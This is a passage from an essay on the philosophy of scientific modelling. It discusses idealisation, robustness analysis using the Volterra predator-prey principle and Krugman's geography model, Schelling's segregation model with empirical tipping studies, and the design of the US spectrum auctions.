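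Rice points out that models of this kind badly misdescribe natural selection. Biologists who use them typically assume an infinite population, offspring exactly like their parents and selection pressures that never change. These assumptions are a good reason not to treat the model as a history of how eiders evolved the habit, but the claim about digestion doesn't depend on them. Heath and colleagues estimated from observations how much energy eiders use and gain by diving, and the comparison with the simpler calculations is evidence that digestion matters.

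### Patterns and mechanisms

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik distinguishes idealisations from the representations they make possible. The assumption that gas molecules are points is an idealisation, and the ideal gas law is an idealised representation. She thinks the law should be approximately true of the gases it explains, but the assumption need not be. She also argues that idealisations help us understand things because they are false.

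Potochnik gives the example of cooperation. Game theorists can use the same model for bacteria and for governments if they assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. A biologist who replaced this assumption with accurate genetics would have a better account of the bacteria, but it would no longer cover governments or show the pattern they share with bacteria. She thinks this is why scientists keep idealised explanations even when they have more accurate ones.

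In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of Potochnik's earlier book, Currie objects that scientists say many true things about patterns. Potochnik agrees, but replies that a truth about the pattern is not by itself a truth about the bacteria. Yet she also holds that we learn from the false assumption that the way the bacteria actually inherit traits doesn't stop them from fitting the pattern. That is a claim about the bacteria, and it could be false. It is also very close to what Strevens thinks we learn from idealisations, so a biologist would need the same evidence on either view.

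The views differ more over mechanisms than over patterns, such as the way pressure varies with volume.

| View | What a good model can show about a pattern | What it can show about a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strevens | The pattern does not depend on the factors that the model distorts | The remaining causes in the model produce the pattern in the target |
| Grüne-Yanoff | Something, even if the model isolates nothing | How a cause works on its own, but only if the modeller has not idealised that cause |
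| Love and Nathan | A simple model can cover many different cases | One aspect of the mechanism, which other models have to supplement |
| Rice | The target shares the pattern if it is in the same universality class | Often nothing, because the pattern may have other causes in the target |
| Potochnik | The target roughly fits the pattern | How the outcome depends on the factor of interest, in simplified form |

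This matters most to someone who wants to change the target. An engineer who knows only that water and the lattice gas flow alike can use the model to study how water moves around a new obstacle. But adding a few parts per million of a long-chain polymer to water flowing fast through a pipe can cut the drag by more than half. The points in the lattice gas have no length and cannot stretch, so nothing in the model corresponds to the polymer. To predict its effect, the engineer needs a model with some true assumptions about the molecules.

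## Does agreement among several false models support their shared conclusion?

An ecologist studying how fishing affects predators and prey cannot build a true model of the sea, and she rarely has a theory that shows how far each false assumption distorts her results. But she can build several models with different false assumptions, as the population biologist Richard Levins recommended in 1966. If the models simplify in different ways, share a biological assumption and all lead to the same result, we can be more confident that the result comes from the shared assumption and not from the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

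A model's result is **robust** if it still follows when the model's assumptions change. To test for this, a modeller changes one assumption at a time and checks whether she can still derive the result. She then looks for what the models that produce the result have in common. In 2006 Michael Weisberg added that she should state, as a general claim, that the result follows wherever those common features are present, and check whether it still holds when the model's numerical values change.

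The philosopher William Wimsatt had by then connected Levins's idea with the way scientists check measurements. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) builds on his account. A long chain of reasoning is less reliable than its weakest step, so five steps that are each 90 per cent reliable give a conclusion that is only 59 per cent reliable. But when several separate lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion, they support it more strongly together than the best of them does alone. Physicists came to accept that molecules are real partly because very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Unrelated errors would have been very unlikely to produce the same number. The question is whether false models can support one another in the same way.

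### Poisoning both species

The example that philosophers discuss most comes from Vito Volterra's work on fish. Fishermen caught less in the Adriatic during the First World War, and predators then made up a larger share of the fish. When fishing recovered, their share fell again. Volterra explained this with two equations, here with invented numbers for *x* prey and *y* predators:

growth of prey per year = 0.5*x* − 0.01*xy*

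growth of predators per year = 0.1 × 0.01*xy* − 0.2*y*

Without predators, the prey grow at a rate of 0.5 a year. Each predator adds 0.01 to the prey's death rate, every ten prey caught produce one new predator, and predators die at a rate of 0.2 a year. If there are *x* prey and *y* predators, predator births balance deaths when 0.001*x* = 0.2, or at 200 prey. The prey hold steady when 0.01*y* = 0.5, or at 50 predators. In this model the two populations cycle around these numbers forever, but over a full cycle they average exactly 200 prey and 50 predators.

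Now suppose that a poison adds 0.1 to the death rate of both species. Predators then die at a rate of 0.3, so they need 300 prey to sustain them. Prey grow at a rate of only 0.4, which supports 40 predators. The prey population therefore rises even though the poison kills prey. This is the **Volterra principle**, and it also applies to fishing, since nets remove both species.

Volterra's equations contain obvious falsehoods. They imply that the prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. A modeller can correct this by replacing the prey's growth rate of 0.5 with 0.5 × (1 − *x*/1,000), so that growth stops at 1,000 prey, the most the environment can carry. The equations also imply that a predator never gets full. She can correct this by dividing each predator's catch by 1 + 0.001*x*, so that a predator among 1,000 prey catches half as many as before.

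Predators may also harm one another by fighting or spreading disease. The last row of the table shows the result of changing Volterra's original equations so that each predator adds 0.02 to the death rate of all the predators.

| Model | Prey, before and after the poison | Predators, before and after | Prey per predator, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's equations | 200 → 300 | 50 → 40 | 4 → 7.5 |
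| With a limit of 1,000 prey | 200 → 300 | 40 → 25 | 5 → 12 |
| With the limit, and predators that get full | 250 → 429 | 47 → 27 | 5.3 → 16 |
| Volterra's equations, with predators that harm one another | 1,200 → 1,100 | 50 → 40 | 24 → 27.5 |

In the last model, the poison reduces the number of prey. With 50 predators and no poison, a predator's death rate is 0.2 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.2. With 40 predators and the poison, it is 0.3 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.1. Because fewer predators fight each other, the survivors live longer despite the poison, and fewer prey are enough to sustain the predator population. In this model, the poison reduces the number of prey whenever an extra predator adds more to other predators' death rate than to the prey's. If each predator added only 0.005 to the others' death rate, the poison would increase the number of prey from 450 to 500.

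In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) claim that the principle is robust. They hold that, other things being equal, a general poison increases the prey and reduces the predators in any pair of species in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. The species in the last row are a counterexample to this form of the principle, because they meet the condition and nothing but the poison changes. A weaker version, that the poison increases the number of prey *per predator*, holds in all four models. This is the version Volterra needed, because the fishery statistics concerned proportions.

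### One proof in place of many models

The four examples in the table suggest that the weaker principle doesn't depend on the details of the model, but they can't establish that. Räz proves the weaker principle for a class of models in *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017). He assumes that the prey's growth rate per head never rises as they become more numerous, that each predator's catch rate rises with the number of prey, and that neither rate depends on the number of predators. The proof doesn't require an exact formula for either rate.

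The idea of the proof is simple. When the populations are steady, the predators eat exactly as many prey as the prey population adds. Therefore

predators ÷ prey = growth per prey ÷ catch per predator

In Volterra's equations this is 0.5 ÷ 2, or one predator for every four prey. The poison shortens predators' lives, so each must catch more to keep the predator population steady, which requires a larger prey population. Because the catch per predator rises and the growth per prey falls, the fraction on the right must shrink.

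The proof covers the first three rows of the table at once. Räz concludes that the models Weisberg had compared were not really independent, because they were all cases of one general model. The proof still gives better support than the three separate calculations, because it shows which features of the models produce the result. It does not cover models in which predators affect one another, and Räz leaves open whether the principle extends to an important group of these.

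We can also use the proof to find where the principle fails. Suppose animals in small groups are bad at finding mates, so the prey's growth per head rises from 0.5 at 200 prey to 0.9 at 300. After the poison there are 300 prey and (0.9 − 0.1)/0.01 = 80 predators. The number of prey per predator falls from 4 to 3.75, so even the weaker version is false. However, the populations would not stay near these figures, because any small disturbance would grow. Räz thinks the principle can fail at a stable equilibrium too, but for a small dose of poison his own condition for stability rules that out. This makes the failure less serious, though a principle about equilibrium isn't much use for populations that never settle near one.

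### What three models are worth

Suppose we start with even odds that a claim is true. Three models each give a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the results are independent, each one triples the odds, which become 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If the second and third models were bound to give the same result as the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the results are partly dependent, the probability falls in between. For example, it is 0.87 if the second and third results each multiply the odds by 1.5.

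The first two rows of the table show how easy it is to miss dependence between models. The prey go from 200 to 300 in both rows, but adding the limit of 1,000 could not have changed this result. The limit changes only the prey's equation, and the number of prey in these models depends only on the predators' equation. Adding the limit does test the claim about predators, because it could have changed that result.

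Probabilities are hard to apply here because whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions isn't a matter of chance. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that the probabilities describe what a modeller can reasonably expect before doing the derivation. Two false assumptions are independent for her if she has no reason to think that when one causes an error, the other will cause the same error. On this view, independence depends on what she knows. A beginner might count the second row as new support for the claim about prey, while anyone who had noticed which equation fixes the number of prey would not. The beginner would be wrong about how much she had learned, so knowing of no reason for dependence is a rather weak guarantee that agreement adds support.

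Wimsatt himself described a case in which a whole field may have made this mistake. Many evolutionary models implied that group selection, in which some groups of organisms survive better than others, has no real effect. He argued that they all simplified groups in the same biased way, and that this had produced the result.

### Factories that gather in one region

Kuorikoski and colleagues think economists test for robustness all the time, often without calling it that. Their main example is a model that Paul Krugman published in 1991 to explain why industry gathers in some regions and not others. Factory workers can move between the model's two identical regions, but farm workers can't. Factories produce more cheaply at larger scale, each makes its own variety of product, and shipping costs money. A new factory brings in workers, who are also customers, and this attracts more factories.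 It also increases competition, which drives factories away. Krugman found that industry gathers in one region when shipping is cheap, economies of scale are large and firms have a lot of power over their prices.

Besides Galilean and tractability assumptions, Kuorikoski and colleagues recognise **substantial assumptions**, which describe the causes the modeller wants to make claims about, such as economies of scale. The most worrying result is one that disappears when she changes a tractability assumption, because it may have come from the mathematics alone.

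Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and his colleagues made transport costs linear instead, and also changed the formula for what consumers want. Krugman's main conclusions still held, even though changing the form of travel costs had been enough to reverse Hotelling's result about shops. Both versions of Krugman's model correctly assume that goods are costly to ship, but they distort the economy in different ways. For example, prices depend on where firms and consumers are under the new consumer formula but not under Krugman's.

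The result did change when Ottaviano and Jacques-François Thisse added transport costs for farm goods, which Krugman's model had left out. They found that industry stays spread across both regions if farm goods are expensive enough to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues count this as the discovery of another cause, because Krugman's mechanism still works as he described where those costs are low.

That is reasonable for farm goods, but the same reasoning could protect any mechanism from criticism. A modeller could credit the mechanism when a result survives a change in assumptions and blame a new cause when it fails. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that one can always read a failure either as a problem with the mechanism or as the effect of a new cause. They suggest asking how confident we were in the old assumption, and whether it makes sense that the result would depend on it in the real world.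 Dependence on the cost of shipping grain is easy to defend, because people can measure that cost and it obviously matters to anyone buying food. A result that appeared only with one formula for consumers' preferences would be much harder to defend.

### Comparing models with one another

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published an influential criticism of Levins. They argued that if we knew one of our models was true, any result shared by all the models would have to be true, even if we didn't know which model was true. But we usually know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true. The models may then agree only because of something they have in common. For example, all models in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population require the population to be infinite, and no real population is.

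Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that modelers assume infinite size to make the mathematics tractable, and that nobody takes it to be an effect of natural selection. They also object that Orzack and Sober treat each model as true or false as a whole, when some of its parts may be true and others false. Suppose we have good evidence for the parts the models share and none for the parts that differ. If we learn that the result follows from the shared parts with any of several different additions, we have more reason to believe the result.

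This answers the objection, but it also shows how much robustness relies on other evidence. Agreement among the models gives us no reason to believe the result unless we have some reason to believe their shared assumptions. Houkes and Vaesen likewise warn in *Robust!* that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models. In a 1993 reply to his critics, Levins said he had meant the method to find the scope and limits of a result, not to replace observation.

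Robert Sugden makes a similar objection, that robustness analysis only compares models with each other and so can't justify a conclusion about the world. In *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) reply that he takes too literally the idea that a model stands in for the real system. They regard modelling as a way of reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness analysis as a check on that reasoning. Such a check can be useful without adding new facts, just as an accountant can find an error by adding the same column in a different order.

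Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argue that robustness analysis is a method of discovery and that philosophers have greatly exaggerated its power, partly because modellers choose their assumptions from the same toolbox, often knowing that they give the desired result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that economists also have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile. They admit that they don't know the direction of the bias, and they partly share the worry about common frameworks.

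They suggest using models of a different kind. Weisberg and Reisman did this for the Volterra principle by simulating individual animals that live, breed and die partly by chance, and they found that the principle held there too. Such a simulation doesn't need Volterra's equations, so it can't share errors that come from them. But it would test what happens when predators harm one another only if its rules allowed them to.

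### Replacing a falsehood with something better

Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, presents defenders of robustness with a dilemma. If a modeller replaces a worrying assumption with a true one, she can use the new model and doesn't need robustness. If she replaces it with another idealisation, she still has a false model.

**De-idealisation** is the replacement of a false assumption with a more accurate one. The limit on prey is an example, since no environment can feed an unlimited number of animals, though the exact formula is still an idealisation. Even if the replacement were completely true, comparing the two models would show when we can keep using the simpler one, which we couldn't learn from the better model alone. Adding the limit changes the number of predators before the poison from 50 to 40, but they still decline afterwards. We can therefore ignore the limit if we only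 want to know whether the poison reduces the number of predators, but not if we want to know how many there are.

Replacing a false assumption with another false one achieves less than replacing it with a true one. If a result follows from iceberg costs and also from linear ones, it doesn't need the iceberg assumption, but it may still need some other false assumption.

The dilemma also leaves out a third option, which is to replace an exact assumption with a more general one. Kuorikoski and colleagues describe a model in which one quantity rises in strict proportion to another. If the result still follows when the first quantity merely rises with the second, it doesn't depend on strict proportion. Räz's proof works the same way. The prey in a real fishery almost certainly don't follow any formula in the table, but it may well be true that their growth per head doesn't rise with their numbers.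 So the general assumption can be true even when every exact version of it is false, and an ecologist can check it without knowing the formula.

Testing one assumption at a time can mislead. Räz discusses a case in which a result survives the removal of either of two idealisations on its own, but no model gives the result when both are removed, just as a door with two bolts stays shut until both are opened. A modeller who tested each idealisation separately would wrongly conclude that both were harmless.

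Because some assumptions remain, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness has confirmatory value only if modellers can deal with *all* the false assumptions, and that they hardly ever can. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that only reality would pass this test. By the same standard, a physicist who used a slightly wrong value for the strength of gravity would not have represented gravity at all.

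They seem right that the standard is too high, but a lower one needs some way to decide which assumptions we can leave untested. The ecologist Henry Horn's model of how one kind of tree replaces another in a forest shows why. Horn showed that his result didn't depend on the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one. He didn't show this for other false assumptions in the model, and Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one successful test wasn't enough to make the result credible.

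### Tests that fail, and tests that nobody can do

Julian Reiss raises a more practical problem in *The explanation paradox*. He argues that economists can seldom test a result for robustness, since they may have nothing to replace a tractability assumption with, and that when they can test it, the result often fails. Hotelling's model is one example. Another comes from auction theory, where a theorem implies that, under certain conditions, different kinds of auction earn the seller the same amount on average. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova point out that this no longer holds if the goods' value to one bidder is related to their value to another, as it would be for companies bidding to drill in the same oilfield.

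Kuorikoski and colleagues don't see such failures as a problem for their method. They say the purpose of robustness analysis is to find out which assumptions a result depends on, not to confirm the result empirically, so finding that a result depends on a false assumption is a success. One of their examples is the theorem that competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The theorem depends on assumptions such as that there is no pollution and that everyone has complete information. The economist Frank Hahn, who helped develop the mathematics, took the theorem to imply that real markets are not efficient, and economists use it to identify the reasons.

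This is a good answer for tests that fail, but not for tests that nobody can do. If a modeller can't replace a doubtful assumption, she doesn't know whether her result depends on it, and the success of robustness analysis elsewhere is no reason to assume it doesn't.

Both sides recommend testing causal claims directly where possible. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that if we intervened in a real predator–prey system and saw the predicted effect, we would have reason to believe the Volterra principle, and robustness would play no part in confirming it. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* describes a more modest role for robustness, in which evidence for the assumptions that several models share indirectly supports the results that follow from those assumptions.

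Robustness analysis can also help in planning such an intervention. An ecologist who had only Volterra's equations might spray an island and expect more prey. If she also knew what happens when predators harm one another, she would first try to measure how much each extra predator raises the death rates of the other predators and of the prey.

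## How do we get from a possible mechanism to an actual one?

Agreement among models can show that a mechanism would produce some result, but not that the mechanism operates in any real place. The best-known example of this gap is a model of segregated housing by the American economist Thomas Schelling. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) showed that people who are willing to live in mixed neighbourhoods could still end up living apart. Finding out whether American cities became segregated this way requires evidence about the cities themselves, which further work on the model cannot provide.

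### Two moves around a lake

Schelling divided a sheet of paper into squares and scattered two kinds of counter over it at random, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a household, and its neighbours are the households on the eight surrounding squares. A household is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. If not, it moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Each move changes other households' neighbourhoods, so some of them may then want to move too. The run ends when every household is content.

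Schelling also tried the idea along a single line, which is easier to follow by hand. Here is a smaller version with twelve households in a ring around a lake, so that the last house stands next to the first:

X X X O O O X O O X X O

Each household wants at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, to be of its own kind. Eight households are content. The seventh, an X, has four O neighbours, and the twelfth, an O, has four X neighbours. The ninth and tenth each have only one neighbour of their own kind.

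The seventh household moves first. The nearest gap where it would be content lies between the ninth and tenth houses, and the others shift along to make room:

X X X O O O O O X X X O

The ninth and tenth households are now content as well, though neither decided to move. Only the last O is still unhappy, and it moves to the edge of the other Os:

X X X O O O O O O X X X

Two households out of twelve have moved, and the two kinds now live on opposite sides of the lake. The average share of a household's neighbours who are of its own kind has risen from 42 to 75 per cent. No household sought this separation. If X and O had alternated all the way round, every household would have had two neighbours of its own kind, and all twelve would have been content.

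Schelling's board had 208 squares and 138 counters, 43 of which initially counted as discontented. On average, about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind at the start and about four-fifths at the end. The share of counters with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10 to about 40 per cent. When he moved the same counters in a different order, the pattern changed but the segregation was stronger.

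Schelling's results were more qualified than the summary people often give of his model, that even a slight preference for one's own kind leads to strong segregation. When there were equal numbers of each kind and everyone demanded that about a third of their neighbours be like them, segregation was only slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. When they demanded half, there were more than four. But when one kind was only half as numerous as the other, a demand for about a third was enough to give the minority two like neighbours for each unlike one.

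In another of Schelling's runs, each household wanted three neighbours of its own kind and did not care how many of the other kind lived nearby. The result looked much like the earlier ones, with just over 75 per cent of neighbours alike. So we cannot tell from a map of a segregated city whether its residents were avoiding the other group or seeking out their own.

### What the chequerboard teaches

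Schelling's model gives a **how-possibly explanation** of segregation. This is an account of how segregation could arise that doesn't include evidence that it did arise that way. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from such an account.

Grüne-Yanoff argues that the chequerboard model refutes the tempting claim that a city can't be sharply divided unless some people want sharp division or institutions enforce it. The model is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, even if it doesn't look much like a real city.

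This is the safest of the accounts, but its success depends on which impossibility claim someone believed. The board alone refutes the claim that neighbourhoods cannot end up four-fifths alike if nobody demands more than half, because that claim is only about how choices add up. To refute the claim that real people with mild preferences cannot produce a divided city, we also need some reason to think that real people could behave enough like the counters. Even a successful refutation is no reason to believe that any particular city became divided this way.

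Sugden thinks we can also use the model to infer what causes segregation in real cities. As Mäki reconstructs his argument, someone who knows that Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and Pittsburgh are segregated, and why, can infer that the same causes are at work in Cleveland. If an imaginary city such as the chequerboard is credible, Sugden thinks we can add it to the sample and reason from it to real cities in the same way.

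However, Cleveland resembles Detroit in many ways, including its laws, mortgage lenders and history. If we have overlooked the real cause of segregation in Detroit, Cleveland probably has that cause too. Schelling's chequerboard contains only the causes he put there, so it cannot share an overlooked cause with Detroit. Inferring from the board to a city is therefore much riskier than inferring from one city to another.

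*How fictional accounts can explain* (Sugden, 2013), a reply to Reiss, defends models as fictions that explain by being similar to real phenomena. Reiss distrusts subjective judgements of similarity, and Sugden objects that he presupposes that science has rational criteria for certifying its explanations as objectively valid. Science may have no such general criteria, but we can still investigate particular similarities, such as whether real households move when their neighbours change.

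Mäki's account explains what such an investigation is for. He thinks Schelling isolated a possible mechanism by leaving out collective action, large differences in income and strict zoning. In this mechanism, each household's move changes the surroundings of others and may cause them to move. Mäki calls the mechanism conceivable because it fits what we generally believe about people and societies. To call it plausible, we would have to think it likely that the mechanism operates in a particular city or group of cities, which requires evidence from those cities as well as general beliefs about people.

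These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Grüne-Yanoff describes what we can learn before we have such evidence, and Sugden's inference becomes reasonable once we have it.

Schelling knew that organised discrimination, legal or illegal, and the separation of rich from poor could also produce segregation. He left both out of his model and allowed that individual choice might be the least important of the three. One sceptic, in the online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but thinks it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America.

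### Tipping in American cities

The best statistical evidence concerns a model related to the chequerboard that Schelling described later in the same paper. In this model, people care about the mix of their whole neighbourhood, and some are more tolerant than others.

In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 100 houses, minority families live in ten and white families in ninety. Ten of the white families would leave if the minority share reached 11 per cent, ten more if it reached 20, ten more at 30, and so on up to 90. At 10 per cent, everyone stays. Then one of the ten least tolerant families moves away for a job, and a minority family buys the house. The share reaches 11 per cent, so the other nine sell, again to minority families, and the share reaches 20. The next ten leave, and this continues until no white families remain, even though the last ten would have stayed at a minority share of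 89 per cent.

This process is called **tipping**. If it happens in real cities, neighbourhoods just below some minority share should change slowly, and those just above it should lose white residents fast. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for this pattern in American census data from 1970 to 2000. They compared census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than a hundred metropolitan areas. For each tract, they calculated the ten-year change in the white population as a percentage of the total population at the start. They counted all non-white and Hispanic residents as minorities.

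They did not know in advance where any city's tipping point was, so they had to estimate it from the data. Chance variation makes some point in any set of data look like the sharpest drop. If they had used the same tracts to find the drop and to measure it, they would too often have found tipping where there was none. They therefore used a random two-thirds of each city's tracts to locate its tipping point, and measured the drop in the remaining third.

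| Decade | Average tipping point (minority share) | Drop in white population growth at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 11.9% | 12.1 percentage points |
| 1980s | 13.5% | 13.6 percentage points |
| 1990s | 14.5% | 7.3 percentage points |

The tipping points ranged from about 5 per cent in Chicago in the 1970s to more than 20 per cent in other cities. Not every city had one. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, white population growth changed smoothly with the minority share.

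A drop like this could have other causes, and Card and colleagues worked out what three of them would imply. Each set of figures in the last column gives the drop in percentage points for the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s.

| Rival explanation | What we should then see | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Tracts past the point also differ in income, unemployment or housing | The drop disappears after allowing for these differences | 12.1, 11.8 and 5.5 remained |
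| White families were leaving dense central cities for other reasons | The drop occurs mainly in central cities | 7.7, 16.5 and 7.3 outside central cities; 10.7, 10.6 and 4.9 inside |
| An existing minority district was spreading outwards | The drop occurs mainly near such districts | 10.3, 20.6 and 2.8 more than five miles away; 7.6, 4.7 and 3.4 within two miles |

The tests are evidence against any of the three being the main explanation, though the estimated drops for single groups of tracts are rather imprecise, especially in the 1990s.

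Card and colleagues also checked a case where one of their model's false assumptions is nearly true. The model assumes a fixed number of houses, so every white family that leaves makes room for a minority family. Most American tracts still had land to build on. In those tracts, tipping mainly slowed population growth, and across the whole sample it went with a sharp fall in new building. But in the quarter of tracts with the least open land, white growth in the 1990s fell by 4.7 points, minority growth rose by the same amount, and total growth did not change. The model was therefore right where the number of houses was nearly fixed, and the room for new building explains why the results differed elsewhere.

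Another sign of the mechanism comes from a national survey of racial attitudes. Tipping points were higher in cities where white people gave more tolerant answers. The difference in attitudes between Memphis and San Diego corresponds to a tipping point about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego. We would expect this if the preferences of white families drive tipping, but it is not conclusive, since prejudiced estate agents and lenders may well be more common in the less tolerant cities.

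All of this is evidence about how white populations shrink or grow as the minority share changes. It does not show what any family was thinking, and it gives little support to the claim that *mild* preferences are to blame. White populations began to fall in tracts where six out of seven residents were still white, while in Schelling's model a counter stayed put if half its neighbours were the same colour. We can't infer preferences directly from the tipping point, because the least tolerant families may start a process that draws in the others, as in the example of the 100 houses. But Card and colleagues also cite surveys in which white respondents preferred a minority share of around 10 per cent and strongly avoided neighbourhoods above 25 per cent. Those preferences are much stronger than the ones in Schelling's model.

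In a later paper, Card and the same co-authors found that tipping goes only one way. Neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, so they could stay mixed. This corrects many versions of Schelling's model, in which mixed neighbourhoods are unstable in both directions and end up either all white or all minority.

The sceptic could still be right about how segregation began. American cities were already segregated by 1970, so white families' choices after that date can't have caused that segregation, though they could have helped to maintain it. Schelling pointed out that complete segregation can sustain itself because nobody will be the first to move into an area dominated by the other group.

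### How sharply do people respond?

A household on the chequerboard moves if just under half of its neighbours are like it, but is fully content if exactly half are. Real people may respond more gradually.

Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, tested whether this matters. In their simulations, strong segregation appeared only when individuals had such a threshold. When simulated people made finer distinctions between neighbourhoods, preferences alone did not lead to segregation. They also examined surveys from Detroit and several other cities that described imaginary neighbourhoods with different racial mixes, and found that people's answers changed gradually with the mix. Together these findings suggest that Schelling's mechanism depends on a kind of preference that people don't have.

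van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, took up this challenge to Schelling. The question between the two teams is whether a population can tip only if the individuals in it have tipping points of their own.

A small calculation shows that a district can tip even if no household has a threshold. Suppose a town has two districts, East and West, and equal numbers of X and O households. Every year each household chooses a district again, and is more likely to choose the one where its own kind makes up a larger share. Each ten-point difference in that share between the districts multiplies the odds of choosing that district by the same factor.

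Suppose 60 per cent of households in East are X, so 40 per cent in West are, a difference of 20 points. If the factor is 1.1, the odds that an X household chooses East are 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 to 1. The share of X in East falls to 55 per cent next year, then 52, and the town returns to an even mix. If the factor is 1.35, the odds are 1.82 to 1, and the share rises to 65 per cent, then 71, then 77, and settles at about 93. The town moves away from an even mix only if the factor is above about 1.22.

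So gradual preferences can lead either to an even mix or to strong segregation. The outcome depends on how much the racial mix matters compared with everything else that affects where people live, such as jobs, rents and family. Bruch and Mare's conclusion can't hold for every gradual preference, though it may hold for the ones they measured. To find out, we need to know how steeply people respond as well as whether they respond smoothly. The town is also far simpler than either team's simulations, and real households move much less often.

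Simulations test whether certain preferences would produce segregation if people acted on them, while surveys test whether people have those preferences, or at least whether they express them when asked about an imaginary street.

In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2024) studied actual behaviour by comparing homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race next door with homeowners whose new neighbour moved in slightly further away on the same block. People on the same block have the same schools, much the same crime and similar house prices, so these can hardly explain a difference between the two groups. Both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move when the new neighbour was next door.

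This is direct evidence that some households move because of who their neighbours are, which is one part of Schelling's mechanism. It doesn't show that their moves lead others to move, or that the moves add up to a segregated city. The study by Card and colleagues provides some evidence on those points but cannot isolate the motive for moving, so neither study would be very convincing without the other.

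### Selling the airwaves

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, doubts that a model like Schelling's amounts to any definite claim about the world until someone has done work of this kind. She calls such models **open formulae**. They have the form "in situations of kind *x*, feature F causes behaviour B", where the modeller has not said what *x* is. The model's assumptions suggest some features that might belong in *x*, but researchers have to find out by experiment which of them matter and what else to add. They have a causal claim that could be true or false only after they have specified *x* in this way.

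Her main example is the sale of radio frequencies in the United States, which *Economic theory and empirical science* (Northcott 2021) also describes in detail. In the early 1990s the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that distributes the spectrum, gained the right to auction licences to telephone companies and other users. It had good reason to be nervous, because auctions in other countries had gone badly. In New Zealand in 1990, a student won the licence for a small-town television station with a bid of $5. In Australia in 1993, an unknown company outbid everyone and then turned out to have no money.

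Game theorists had been studying auctions for years, and their models gave the designers ideas about what to look for. The earlier claim that open auctions tend to give goods to whoever values them most is an open formula, meaning that it applies to situations of kind *x*, where *x* is left unspecified.

But suppose some licences are worth more together. Company A would pay $10 million for a licence in either of two neighbouring regions, but $30 million for the pair. Company B wants only the eastern licence and values it at $14 million. Company C wants only the western one and values it at $18 million. The total value is highest, at $32 million, if B and C get one licence each.

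In an open auction, B drops out when the eastern price passes $14 million. The western price is still $12 million, so A expects to get both licences for about $26 million and keeps bidding. But C keeps bidding on the western licence until the price reaches $18 million. A is already committed to the eastern licence, and the western one would add $20 million to the value of its holdings, so it outbids C. A pays about $32 million for licences worth $30 million to it, and both licences have gone to the wrong company. So the formula is false if *x* includes cases like this one. Allowing bids for whole packages might help, but it creates other difficulties, and the commission was selling thousands of licences.

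No available model covered more than a few of these complications. The models typically assumed a single item for sale and perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and theorists could not say what would happen when all these assumptions failed together. The designers therefore ran laboratory trials in which people bid under the proposed rules. Bids sometimes rose in bubbles that theory had not predicted, and the bubbles depended on exactly what bidders knew about their rivals' behaviour.

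The trials also showed that the effect of a rule depended on exactly how the designers implemented it and on the other rules in force. The designers had to test each set of rules as a whole, and test it again after every important change, because nobody could measure the rules' contributions separately and add them up, as a physicist adds forces.

The final rules ran to more than 130 pages. In each auction, the commission sold all the licences at the same time, in open rounds, and accepted bids only on individual licences. Bidders had to pay deposits, keep bidding actively and raise their bids by set amounts. Between 1994 and 1996, seven auctions raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected.

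Northcott credits this success to the experiments and the designers' knowledge of local conditions, though newspapers hailed it as a triumph for game theory. He points out that officials in New Zealand and Australia had access to much the same theory. This supports his view but doesn't settle the matter, since those officials may have used the theory badly. His better evidence is that the final design did not follow from any model, and that the rules' effects in the laboratory were too unstable for anyone to combine them. Swiss officials could study the American success before their own auction in 2000, but they still sold four licences to four colluding companies for a fifteenth of the expected price.

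Northcott draws from this the general lesson that philosophers worry too much about idealisation. He thinks what matters is whether a theory brings **empirical success**, by which he means successful prediction, intervention, or explanation of past events. Physicists may ignore air resistance because their theory has had such success. He thinks most economic theory falls short of this standard. One study found that forecasters had collectively expected only three of 60 recessions.

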